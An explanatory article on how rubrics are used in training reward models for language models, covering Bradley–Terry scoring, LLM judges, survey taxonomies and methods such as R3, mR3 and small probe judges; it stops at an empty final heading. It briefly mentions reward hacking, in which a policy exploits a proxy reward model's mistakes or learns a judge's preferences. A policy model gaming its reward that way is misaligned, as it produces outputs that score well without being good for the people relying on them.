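# Rubrics in reward model training: the roles they play and how well they work

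## What a reward model and a rubric are

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's outputs, so that the language model can learn to produce outputs that score higher. A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging an output, often with a weight for each criterion. In reward model training, a rubric can form part of the reward model's input, supply the scores that the reward model learns to predict, or help developers build the training data.

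### Why training needs a score

A chat model starts out as a network that continues text. Developers use supervised fine-tuning to make it answer questions, training it to reproduce example outputs one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model, now called the policy, writes a whole response, which receives a score called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning gives the model information about which responses are better and which to avoid, whereas supervised fine-tuning only gives it a particular response to copy.

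A common algorithm for this step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. It then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running code against its tests. These are called verifiable rewards. No such program can check whether medical advice is sound, and people cannot read the hundreds of thousands of responses that a policy may write during training. So developers ask people to judge a limited number of responses, then train a reward model to imitate those judgments and score the rest. In classical reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, such as the score in a game.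 Lambert describes the reward model as a learned proxy that takes the environment's place. Because it is only a proxy, the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes, which is known as reward hacking.

### Learning a score from preference pairs

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. In an invented example used throughout, a patient who takes a blood thinner asks whether ibuprofen is safe. Both responses refer the patient to a doctor or pharmacist. Response A warns that the combination can cause bleeding, but its wording is technical and it offers no alternative. Response B names an alternative painkiller and uses plain language, but never mentions bleeding. An annotator prefers A.

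To learn from such a label, the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to preferences. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every item i has a hidden strength p(i) greater than zero, and that a judge prefers i to j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). If one writes each strength as e raised to a score r, the probability comes to depend only on the difference between the two scores:

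P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −ln σ(r(better) − r(worse))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is σ(1.2 − 0.4) = 0.69. The loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the annotator preferred A, and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if the annotator preferred B. Training lowers the loss over many thousands of pairs, which widens the gap between scores when the model ranks a pair correctly and pushes them towards the opposite order when it does not. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the probabilities or losses, because these depend only on the difference between the scores. A Bradley–Terry score of 1.2 therefore means only that the model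 ranks the response above one with a score of 0.4, not that the response is good.

The network is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number. This is called a scalar reward model, and it gives no explanation for its score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes this architecture and this loss as standard, and notes that the labels usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both. Once trained, the model can supply rewards for reinforcement learning. It can also rank a batch of responses so that only the best one reaches the user, which is called best-of-N sampling.

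*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the main weaknesses of this training method. The labels don't allow ties. The scores impose a consistent ranking, although people who prefer A to B and B to C do not always prefer A to C. Longer responses tend to score higher. Every quality of a response is combined into one number, so the trade-off between safety and helpfulness is hidden inside the network.

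For rubrics, the collapse matters most. The label on the ibuprofen pair records that A won, but not that the bleeding warning was the reason. If A also happens to be longer, a reward model that has only learned to favour length fits the label just as well. Lambert recounts that Meta's Llama 2 team tried to get more information from each comparison by adding a margin to the loss, so that a response which annotators rated far better had to win by more; the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing returns. Even with a margin, the training data shows only how much better A was, not why it was better.

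### Reward models that write out their reasoning

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write. It receives the prompt, one or two responses and instructions, then writes an assessment that ends with a score or a verdict. The simplest version, called LLM-as-a-judge, needs no training because a developer just prompts a general-purpose model to act as the judge. One widely copied prompt, from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, contains instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to explain the comparison, and to disregard the order and length of the responses. These instructions already include a list of criteria, though the judge does not score each one separately.

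Developers can also train such a judge. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric-based reward models that has not been peer reviewed, describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the two usual methods. It presents supervised fine-tuning as a way to teach a model the desired format and how to break a task into parts, which requires many good examples. Reinforcement learning needs no worked examples of the reasoning. Typically, the judge writes an assessment of a preference pair and earns a reward when its verdict agrees with the label. The reward model takes the policy's usual place in the algorithm, so developers can train it with GRPO in the same way.

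### The rubric and its score

Rubrics come from educational assessment. *The Rules of the Game*, by Liu, Jin and colleagues, explains that a rubric in that field is a scoring guide that names the aspects of an answer to assess and describes stronger and weaker performance on each. Educators used rubrics partly to counter the halo effect, the tendency of a grader's overall impression to influence every particular judgment. They distinguish holistic rubrics, which give one overall mark, from analytic rubrics, which give a separate mark for each criterion. Work on language models mostly uses the analytic form.

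Formally, a rubric is a set of k criteria, each with a description and a weight w. A judge gives the response a mark c on each criterion, either 0 or 1 or something in between, and the score is the weighted average:

S = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Dividing by the total weight keeps scores comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. A rubric for the ibuprofen question might look like this (the criteria and weights are again invented):

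| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of the bleeding risk | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Refers to a doctor or pharmacist | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Names an alternative | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses plain language | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | **11** | **8/11 = 0.73** | **6/11 = 0.55** |

Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these numbers can be interpreted on their own. Response A satisfies 73% of the rubric by weight. But the scores depend heavily on the weights. B would win by three criteria to two if the weights were equal, and would also win if the weight on the bleeding warning fell below 3. Even with the current weights, B scores more than half the marks despite omitting the one fact that could keep the patient out of hospital. Some methods therefore depart from the weighted average. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* describes schemes in which a safety criterion acts as a veto, and others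 that give a reward only if the response satisfies every criterion. Under an all-criteria scheme, both A and B would get no reward.

This rubric is instance-specific, meaning it was written for a single prompt. A fixed rubric is used for all prompts, so its criteria have to be general, such as "contains correct information".

### Explicit and implicit aggregation

In explicit aggregation, the judge scores each criterion separately, as with the four yes-or-no questions in the ibuprofen example, and a formula combines the scores. In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole rubric, including the weights, and returns one overall rating, such as 7 out of 10.

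With explicit aggregation, a developer can see where a response lost marks, and can change a weight and recompute the score without calling the judge again. However, this method may need a separate call for each criterion, and the weighted average treats the criteria as independent even though they often overlap. Implicit aggregation takes one call, and the judge can take into account that a missing bleeding warning makes the rest of the response nearly worthless. But nobody can see how much each criterion counted, and, according to *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, the order in which the prompt lists the criteria can skew the result.

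### Rewarding a policy directly

A developer with a rubric and a capable judge can skip the reward model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for medicine and science. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote a rubric for each of about 20,000 prompts per field, using a reference answer as a guide. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses to each prompt. GPT-4o-mini, which was prompted but not trained for the task, judged the responses against the rubric, and GRPO updated the policy.

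On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the best variant scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a policy trained on the same judge's plain ratings from 1 to 10. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was 7%. The HealthBench figure may overstate the improvement, because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, and the policy may have learned its preferences as well as better medicine. The multiple-choice result is largely free of this problem.

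Another experiment, tested on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer behind it. Plain ratings led to a score of 23.9%. Showing the judge the reference answer without a rubric raised the score to 31.7%, and a rubric written from the reference answer raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics that a language model wrote without a reference reached 32.0%, about the same as the reference alone. Showing the judge a reference answer was therefore enough to get much of the gain over plain ratings, and the rubric added about four points.

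Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall from implicit aggregation, and they warn that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle". Their fixed rubric of four generic criteria did worse than the instance-specific ones, which they attribute to generic criteria missing what a particular prompt requires. Removing the importance labels used to weight the criteria gave 38.8%, against 37.2% with them, whereas keeping only the essential criteria gave 34.9%. On this evidence, having a broad rubric matters more than weighting it carefully, at least when a model has written both the criteria and the labels.

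### Why train a reward model

In that experiment, the rubric changed only the policy. When a reward model is trained with rubrics, they change the parameters of the model that does the scoring, whether or not it is given a rubric afterwards. Since a prompted judge already works, this extra training needs a justification.

Cost is the most obvious one. A single pass over the medical prompts in *Rubrics as Rewards*, with 16 responses per prompt, produces about 320,000 responses. Explicit aggregation over an average of 7.5 criteria would require 2.4 million judgments. If each judgment is a call to a large general-purpose model, these calls soon make up most of the experiment's cost. A scalar reward model processes each response once and outputs a number. A generative reward model is more expensive because it also generates text, but a small trained judge may still be cheaper than a large prompted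 one.

Prompted judges are also unstable. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists their known biases: they may favour a response because of its position in the prompt, because of its length, or because they wrote it, and their judgements depend on details in the wording of their instructions. Rubrics reduce this problem but don't remove it. When Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with four different judges, the results ranged from 22.0% to 25.4% with plain ratings and from 25.0% to 27.9% with rubrics. Rubrics raised every score, most for the smallest judge, but the spread between judges barely narrowed. Training the judge is a more direct remedy, since developers can correct its errors against labelled examples. Gunjal and colleagues name specialised evaluators and generative reward models as possible next steps.

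The third consideration is that a trained reward model can be reused. It can filter data for supervised fine-tuning, rank candidate responses to a user's question, and score the next policy as well as the current one. A prompted judge can do all of this too, but its cost recurs with every judgment, and these jobs require many judgments.

However, Wolfe notes that a conventional reward model trained on preferences needs many comparisons, can learn to reward artefacts such as length and formatting, and doesn't give developers fine control over what it rewards. A written standard is much easier to revise. If a hospital decided that every answer about blood thinners must also describe the warning signs of bleeding, developers could add one line to a prompted judge's rubric, but they would need new labelled pairs and another round of training to update a scalar reward model.

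## How surveys classify the roles of rubrics

Between May and August 2026, four groups published surveys of rubrics for language models. Each classifies the work differently, so the same method can appear under largely unrelated headings. The phrase "uses a rubric" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the reward model must be given a rubric every time it scores a response, or that developers needed one only to build the training data.

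### The three roles in *The Rules of the Game*

Liu and colleagues deal with reward model training most directly. They list 24 methods that use rubrics to train a policy and 13 that use them to train a reward model. They sort the 13 by the rubric's role: interpretability, reward signals or data construction.

Interpretability has two branches. In one, rubric-grounded reasoning, the reward model receives a rubric and the candidate responses, writes out how the responses compare on the criteria, and then gives its verdict. The seven methods in this branch are R3, mR3, CDRRM (which the survey also spells CDPRM), RRM, OMNI-RRM, C2 and DeltaRubric. Five of them begin with supervised fine-tuning, usually on reasoning that a stronger "teacher" model has written.

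In the other branch, rubric-dimension scoring, small prediction layers on top of a language model output a separate score for each criterion, and a further step combines these scores into one reward. The reward model writes no reasoning. For the ibuprofen question, it might give response A a high score for safety and a low one for plain language, so a developer could see what produced the total. This branch includes ArmoRM, Critic Rubrics and MR-RML.

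The reward-signals category covers training the reward model itself with reinforcement learning. This training usually rewards the model when its verdict matches the label, regardless of its reasoning. METAJUDGE and Proxy-GRM add a reward that depends on the model's reasoning or on the quality of the rubric it writes.

In data construction, developers use the rubric as a guide when creating preference pairs, so the reward model is less likely to learn artefacts such as length. Liu and colleagues give one example, CROME.

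The three categories therefore contain ten, two and one methods. The survey's table marks all ten interpretability methods, and none of the other three, as having a rubric in their input. Nine of the 13 methods write out reasoning. Of these, three use supervised fine-tuning alone, three use reinforcement learning alone, and three use both. The other four methods train a model that outputs numbers, using the Bradley–Terry loss, mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted and annotated scores), or both.

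In August, Liu and colleagues posted a revised version that has not been peer reviewed. Its text discusses the same 13 methods under the same three roles. They dropped the May version's claim to be the first comprehensive survey of rubrics for language models and now claim only a "comprehensive overview and unified taxonomy". *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, which appeared within a week of the May version, likewise describes itself as the first systematic survey of rubric reward models.

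### Which part of the system learns

*Seeing the Forest and the Trees* divides a rubric reward model into a generator, which writes the criteria, and a judge, which applies them. It classifies methods by which part developers train. Some train only the generator, for example on human preference data, and leave the judging to an existing model. Others train only the judge, and still others train both, either as two models or as one that writes a rubric and then applies it. Methods also differ in how the training works, from prompting alone to reinforcement learning.

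This scheme exposes a gap in the list of 13, because Liu and colleagues cover rubric generators in a different part of their survey, on rubric construction. That part includes Rubric-ARM, which trains a generator and a judge in alternation, and OpenRubrics, even though that project also trained a reward model, Rubric-RM. Neither is among the 13, so a reader who looked only at that table would underestimate how much work there is on training models to write criteria.

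The distinction also matters for interpreting results. If a new system picks the better response more often, its criteria may have improved, or its judge may apply them better. The system's overall accuracy doesn't show which, so developers have to hold one part fixed and change the other.

### What the reward evaluates

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides rubric rewards by level. Output-level rewards evaluate the finished response, while process-level rewards evaluate the intermediate steps. Process-level rewards are used because a policy can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, which an output-level reward would treat the same as sound reasoning.

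They also classify each rubric by granularity, as holistic, analytic or atomic. An atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question. The ibuprofen rubric, with its four yes-or-no criteria, is output-level and atomic.

One drawback of the division by level is that it does not show which methods train a reward model. Under the heading "rubric reward modeling", Chen and colleagues discuss both methods that train one, such as CROME, and methods that reward a policy directly, such as *Rubrics as Rewards*.

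The other drawback is that it is unclear whose process counts. Chen and colleagues list RM-R1 as a process-level method because it writes a rubric for the prompt and then works through the criteria. But those steps are the reward model's, and it uses them to evaluate a finished response, so by their own definition RM-R1 looks like an output-level method. Critic Rubrics fits the process-level label better because it evaluates an agent's sequence of actions.

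### How general the criteria are and where they come from

*The Rules of the Game* and the survey by Chen and colleagues both distinguish fixed criteria from criteria written for one prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) makes this distinction the main axis of its classification and describes it in terms from Bayesian statistics, where a prior is what one believes before seeing an observation and a posterior is what one believes afterwards.

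Here the observation is the prompt x. The prior P(R) covers general principles that apply to every prompt, such as "contains correct information". The posterior P(R | x) covers the criteria that suit this prompt, such as "warns of the bleeding risk". Constitutional AI is at one end of the range because it uses the same written principles for every prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* produces one rubric per prompt, which Shan and Shao call a point estimate of the posterior. Self-evolving systems are at the other end because they keep changing their criteria as the policy changes.

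The framework yields one practical suggestion. If a single rubric is only an estimate of what matters, a policy can exploit the accidents of its wording. Averaging the reward over several rubrics for the same prompt might make this harder:

r(x, y) = E[A(s(c₁, x, y), …, s(c_K, x, y))]

In this formula, s is the score on one criterion, A combines the scores, and E averages over rubrics drawn from P(R | x). Shan and Shao call this an open hypothesis and present the framework as an analytical abstraction. Most systems they survey have no explicit prior, no likelihood and no calibrated uncertainty, so "posterior" mostly means "written for this prompt".

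The axis also has little to do with reward model training, which Shan and Shao's overview of methods lists only as an entry in the optimisation method column. OpenRubrics and RRD, which refines coarse rubrics into narrower criteria, both have that entry. Two methods could share a position on the axis even if one trained a reward model and the other prompted an existing judge.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) groups rubrics by four sources. People can write the criteria, as in Prometheus 2; a system can derive them from the user's instruction, as in TICK; the reward model can write its own, as in DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1; or developers can draw on a reusable library, such as RubricHub. The source affects what can go wrong. For example, if a model writes the rubric and leaves out the bleeding warning, the resulting assessment may be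 fluent but still reward the wrong response.

This group also defines rubric-based reward models more narrowly, requiring the model to receive criteria as input or write them before judging. ArmoRM does neither, so their survey classifies it as an ordinary discriminative model, meaning one that outputs only numbers. *The Rules of the Game*, by contrast, presents ArmoRM as a leading example of a rubric method. The two classifications differ on whether criteria still count as a rubric when they exist only as labels for a model's outputs. They should count in a report on training, because they determine what the model learns even if it never receives them as input.

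Chen and colleagues instead classify criteria by what they are grounded in. Task-grounded criteria come from the requirements of the task, behaviour-grounded criteria from things that models have done, and knowledge-grounded criteria from outside standards such as professional guidelines. Even with identical wording, the bleeding criterion would be knowledge-grounded if a developer took it from a clinical guideline, but behaviour-grounded if the developer added it after noticing that responses kept omitting the warning.

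### Where the three roles overlap

Of these schemes, the three roles in *The Rules of the Game* come closest to describing what happens in reward model training. But only two of them, "reward signals" and "data construction", are places where a rubric enters training, while "interpretability" is a benefit that developers hope to gain.

A method from any category can be interpretable. METAJUDGE and Proxy-GRM both write out their reasoning, according to the survey's own table, so a developer can read their assessments as easily as those of R3. Readable reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model is interpretable. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* warns that a model may reach the correct verdict even though the rubric it relied on was incomplete or redundant. Interpretability should therefore be tested for each model, not assumed from the category it is placed in.

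The table's label for the same category, "control and interpretability", adds control as a second benefit, but the category's members do not offer it equally. A developer can give R3 a new criterion by writing it into the input. ArmoRM has no output for a criterion that was absent from its training, so adding one requires new labels and more training. The tick for "rubric in input" is therefore doubtful for ArmoRM. It is also doubtful for MR-RML. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* groups MR-RML with CROME as methods that put rubric knowledge into the judge's parameters, so the two surveys disagree about whether MR-RML and CROME belong together.

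Several of the ten interpretability methods also fit another category. As Liu and colleagues describe them, OMNI-RRM is given extra reward for referring to every criterion it receives, and C2 is rewarded for recognising whether a rubric is helpful or misleading, so both use rubric-based reward signals. CDRRM trains on reasoning that follows rubrics distilled from preference pairs, which is a form of data construction.

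DeltaRubric is classified as an interpretability method and Proxy-GRM as a reward-signal method, although the two are similar. Both generate a rubric before judging, and their training rewards rubrics that lead to better judgments. The reason for the different classifications may be that DeltaRubric passes its rubric from a planner role to a verifier role, whereas Proxy-GRM writes the rubric and the verdict in one sequence.

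The survey's two descriptions of RRM are also hard to reconcile. According to the text, RRM's reinforcement learning rewards accurate preference judgments. According to the table, RRM uses process-level rewards to reduce "false-positive reasoning", in which a correct answer hides a faulty derivation. The text may describe the reward that trains RRM, and the table the reward that RRM gives a policy. The August text repeats the first description unchanged.

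Rule Based Rewards, a safety method from OpenAI, falls outside the 13. Liu and colleagues put it under policy training, in a group for advanced reward design, although they explain that its weights are fitted so that preferred responses score higher than rejected ones. Ordinary reward models are trained on the same principle, but the training adjusts the parameters of a large network instead of the weights of a rubric. Chen and colleagues classify the method as an output-level reward, and Shan and Shao mention it as a set of rules that reward a policy directly. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* cites it as a rule-based reward model, and contrasts that type with rubric reward models, saying it has no learned objective of its own. The method belongs in an account of reward model training because it learns from preference pairs how much each criterion counts.

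### Classifying by place of entry

A more consistent approach is to ask where the rubric enters. There are six places, and the criterion "warns of the bleeding risk" can illustrate all of them:

- **Input:** the developer includes the criterion in the text that the reward model reads.
- **Prediction target:** the reward model learns to predict how well a response meets the criterion.
- **Weights:** a judge marks the criterion, and training determines how much that mark counts.
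- **Model's own output:** the reward model learns to write the criterion itself when it sees a question about blood thinners.
- **Reward term:** during training, the reward model earns extra reward if its explanation identifies the missing warning.
- **Training data:** the developer deletes the warning from response A and adds the two versions to the preference data, with the original labelled better.

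The table gives one method for each place and its category in *The Rules of the Game*.

| Place of entry | Is a rubric still needed when the reward model is used? | Example | Category in *The Rules of the Game* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Yes, someone must supply it | R3 | Interpretability: rubric-grounded reasoning |
| Prediction target | No, the criteria are built into the model's outputs | ArmoRM | Interpretability: rubric-dimension scoring |
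| Weights | Yes, a judge must mark each criterion | Rule Based Rewards | Policy training: advanced reward design |
| Model's own output | Yes, but the model writes it | Proxy-GRM | Reward signals |
| Reward term | No | METAJUDGE | Reward signals |
| Training data | No | CROME | Data construction |

A method can belong in more than one row. ArmoRM predicts criterion scores and also learns how to weight them. Proxy-GRM writes a rubric and receives an extra reward for the rubric's quality. Listing each method under both of its roles is more accurate than choosing one.

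The second column matters to anyone who runs the model. If the rubric is an input, developers can revise the standard without retraining, as they can with a prompted judge. But they must pay for a suitable rubric for every new prompt, and a poor rubric can cause even a good judge to score responses wrongly. If the rubric was used only to build the training data, scoring a response costs no more than with any other reward model of the same type, but developers must retrain the model to change the standard.

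Three looser terms describe some of the roles in the table. A rubric is a "scoring guide" when the reward model takes it as input, and also when the model writes a rubric and then follows it. It is a "structured target" when the model learns to predict a score for each criterion. "Auxiliary signal" best describes the reward term, where the rubric supplements the reward for a correct verdict. The weights row combines a scoring guide for the judge with a learned rule for adding up the marks. None of the three terms fits the training-data row well, because the reward model there receives neither the rubric nor a score derived from it, only pairs of responses that someone chose or wrote using the rubric.

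## Training a judge to follow a given rubric

The simplest way to use a rubric in a reward model is to include it in the input. The judge reads the rubric along with the prompt and responses, then reasons before giving a score or a preference. To get a small, cheap model to do this well, developers usually collect rubric-based judgments from a stronger teacher model and train the small model to reproduce them with supervised fine-tuning.

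In the ibuprofen example, one training input might contain the patient's question, response B and the criterion "warns of the bleeding risk". The target output would be a short explanation that B suggests another painkiller but never mentions bleeding, followed by the verdict "not met". Training on enough examples with different criteria is meant to teach the model to apply criteria that weren't in its training data.

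### Prometheus

The method goes back to Prometheus, a judge that Kim, Shin and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its training set, the Feedback Collection, held about 100,000 examples, each scoring a single response against a detailed rubric. Prometheus 2 (2024) used 300,000 examples and added preference pairs. *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for Prometheus 2, merging the parameters of separately trained models worked better than training one model to both score single responses and compare pairs. A later version, M-Prometheus, extended the approach to other languages by translating the data.

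Prometheus accepts any criterion but scores only on a five-point scale, so it cannot give a plain yes or no. It also seems to depend on the style of rubric it was trained on. On FeedbackBench, a test set from the Prometheus project, the 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2 had the highest rank correlation with the reference scores (0.79) of any model that Anugraha and colleagues compared. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of preference pairs covering chat, mathematics, code and safety, it picked the better response only 55.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

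### R3

R3, short for "robust rubric-agnostic reward", was an attempt to build a judge that works with more kinds of rubric and more kinds of task. By "rubric-agnostic", Anugraha and colleagues mean that R3 is not tied to particular criteria but must be given some. Their discussion of related work confusingly calls R3 "rubric-free", which fits neither this definition nor the method.

R3 covers three scoring formats. In the pointwise format, the judge gives a single response an integer from 1 to 5. In the pairwise format, it picks the better of two responses. In the binary format, it decides whether a response is acceptable, for example whether a summary is faithful to its source.

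The training data came from 45 public sources with more than 4 million examples in total. Having a teacher write reasoning for all of them would have cost too much, so Anugraha and colleagues first cut the pool to 20,000. They turned each example's instruction and input into a vector, grouped similar vectors into clusters, and picked examples from each cluster one at a time. Each pick maximised

λ · sim(x, cluster centre) − (1 − λ) · (highest similarity between x and any example already picked)

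where sim measures how similar two vectors are and λ sets the balance between the two terms. An example therefore scored well if it was typical of its cluster but unlike the earlier picks.

Most of these examples had no rubric. For pairwise and binary tasks, the team filled in rubric templates, choosing at random among three phrasings so that the judge would not come to depend on one. For pointwise tasks, they kept any original rubric and used GPT-4.1 mini to write the missing ones. The teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, then generated reasoning, a short explanation and a score for every example. About a fifth of the reasoning was long-winded or repetitive, and GPT-4.1 mini summarised any output longer than 4,096 tokens.

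The team then applied two filters. The first removed every example on which the teacher's score differed from the label in the original dataset, which left about 14,000. This stops the judge from copying the teacher's wrong verdicts, although a right verdict can still rest on poor reasoning. The second removed examples that were too easy, meaning those that a small model, Qwen3-4B, scored correctly five times out of five without writing any reasoning. About 4,000 remained, and the team trained models on both the larger and the smaller set.

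The table shows preference accuracy before and after training on the 14,000 examples. RewardBench is another benchmark of preference pairs.

| Base model | RM-Bench, before | RM-Bench, after | RewardBench, before | RewardBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0% | 80.6% | 81.8% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.4% | 81.4% | 82.7% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.7% | 89.6% |

The two smaller models gained between 5.7 and 9.0 points, but the largest gained 2.5 points on one benchmark and less than one on the other. The 14B judge had much of its accuracy before training. The gap between R3 and RM-R1, which writes its own rubric, is also smaller than in the headline results when both methods start from the same 14B model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. In that comparison, R3 scored higher on RM-Bench (82.4% to 81.5%) and lower on RewardBench (88.1% to 88.9%).

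It is harder to tell how well R3 works with unfamiliar rubrics. Anugraha and colleagues argue that every test example requires R3 to use an unfamiliar rubric, since each rubric is generated for its own example and none is shared between training and test data. But this leaves no results on familiar rubrics for comparison. And because the pairwise rubrics come from templates, a new one may be similar to those in the training data.

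### What the rubric contributes

An experiment on the 14B model tested which parts of the R3 recipe mattered. With fine-tuning that adjusted only a small set of added parameters, the full recipe scored 83.5% on RM-Bench. Removing the teacher's reasoning lowered this to 71.2%, and removing the rubrics lowered it to 76.3%. Choosing the training examples at random instead of for diversity gave 77.0%. All three results are below the 81.5% that Qwen3-14B scored before this fine-tuning, so fine-tuning a capable model on the wrong data can make it a worse judge. Removing the short explanation barely lowered the score, to 83.1%.

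A rubric's criteria may contribute less than one would expect. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) examined small, untrained judges grading written answers. On the essays that had no rubric, the judges disagreed with each other about as much as elsewhere (0.080 of full marks, compared with 0.085 and 0.092 on two other sets of answers), but they gave all the essays similar marks. This lowered the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in marks that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges, to 0.466, compared with 0.94 to 0.98 on the other sets. The essays may really have been similar in quality, and only human graders could settle that. Where there was a rubric, nearly all of its effect came from the official answer it contained, and the criteria and performance levels added only a little consistency. Gunjal and colleagues found something similar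 in medicine, where a reference answer alone produced much of the gain over plain ratings.

### mR3

R3's training data was entirely in English. *mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 72 languages, starting from more than 3 million examples. GPT-4.1 wrote several paraphrased versions of each missing rubric, and the teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

Training a multilingual judge involves a choice that did not arise for R3, which is what language to use for the rubric and for the judge's reasoning. If a patient asks about ibuprofen in Indonesian, for example, each could be in Indonesian or English. The teacher judged each example in three ways: with an English rubric and English reasoning, with a translated rubric and English reasoning, and with both in the language of the input. The team kept an example only if all three verdicts were correct,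 so that later comparisons between the settings would use the same examples. They also discarded examples that the smaller GPT-OSS-20B judged correctly in all five attempts. From the remaining 441,199 examples, they selected 100,000, favouring the difficult ones. Training on these from easiest to hardest gave better results than the other orders they tried.

The 14B version of mR3 averaged 85.0% on four benchmarks of preference pairs, about a point more than its teacher, which has roughly nine times as many parameters. However, Qwen3-14B already averaged 83.9% before this training. The 4B model gained more, rising from 80.4% to 83.0%. The 14B model improved most on RTP-LX, a multilingual test of recognising toxic content, where its F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) rose from 78.4 to 90.2. The teacher still scored slightly higher on that test and on tests of general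 knowledge and mathematics.

English remained the best language for both the rubric and the reasoning. Training helped most when the judge had to reason in the language of the input, and the trained judge did better that way than the untrained model did in English. Twenty native speakers of 12 languages rated the reasoning of the 14B models from 1 to 3. mR3 averaged 2.78 for factual correctness and 2.67 for logic, compared with 2.06 and 2.05 for Qwen3-14B. Better reasoning could matter more than a point of accuracy to a hospital that wants its own staff to check the judge's work.

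### Judging one criterion at a time

R3 and mR3 return one verdict on the whole rubric. Explicit aggregation instead needs a judge that can decide, with little compute, whether a response meets a single criterion. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how small such a judge can be.

To get labelled data, they first built a benchmark, PointRubric, from 3,000 questions in OpenRubrics. They rewrote each question's rubric as six criteria, two for strict requirements and four for softer qualities such as clarity. Each question then received four responses: one meant to earn full marks, one meant to earn few marks, one that met part of the rubric, and one written without access to the rubric. GPT-4o labelled whether each response met each criterion. After filtering, the benchmark contained 1,042 questions and 25,008 labels.

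Accuracy on PointRubric therefore means agreement with GPT-4o. Members of the research team checked 600 of GPT-4o's decisions and agreed with 90.9% of them by weight. Most disagreements concerned softer criteria such as completeness. The design makes part of the benchmark easy, since a quarter of the responses have full marks and another quarter score no more than 3 out of 10. For a harder test, Xie and colleagues labelled a second set the same way, using 1,500 science questions with the rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*.

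They compared three ways of getting a decision from the same model. A generative judge writes its verdict. A logprob judge compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next word, without generating any text. A probe is a small linear classifier that reads the model's internal state at the last token of the input and outputs the probability that the response meets the criterion. Training a probe leaves the language model unchanged. The table gives weighted accuracy on PointRubric, and its last column covers generative judges fine-tuned on GPT-4o's verdicts.

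| Model size | Generative | Logprob | Probe | Generative, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 37.0% | 58.2% | 80.2% | 56.0% |
| 1.7B | 51.8% | 76.6% | 87.5% | 90.2% |
| 4B | 79.0% | 89.3% | 91.3% | 80.8% |
| 8B | 88.8% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 84.6% |

Fine-tuning turned the 1.7B model from a near-useless judge into one of the best in the table, but made the 8B model worse. The probe's scores varied much less with model size, and its advantage was larger on the science questions. On those questions, the 1.7B model scored 0.443 as a generative judge, 0.708 after fine-tuning and 0.835 with a probe, measured by macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally. A probe trained on only 100 labelled questions reached 0.805. The small model apparently contains much of the information needed to judge a criterion, but its written verdicts often don't reflect it.

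A probe loses accuracy on unfamiliar material. On responses from two other model families, the score fell to 0.741. A probe trained on science rubrics scored 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medicine. A probe also provides no reasoning, so a developer can see that response B failed the bleeding criterion but not why.

The 1.7B probe worked well as a reward for training a policy to answer science questions. GPT-4o's rubric score for the policy rose from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 when the reward came from an 8B generative judge, which took 10.7 times as long to judge responses. The 4B and 8B probes agreed with GPT-4o more often than the 1.7B probe did, but their policies reached only 0.588 and 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many responses nearly the same extreme score, which gave GRPO little difference to learn from.

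### Combining several teachers

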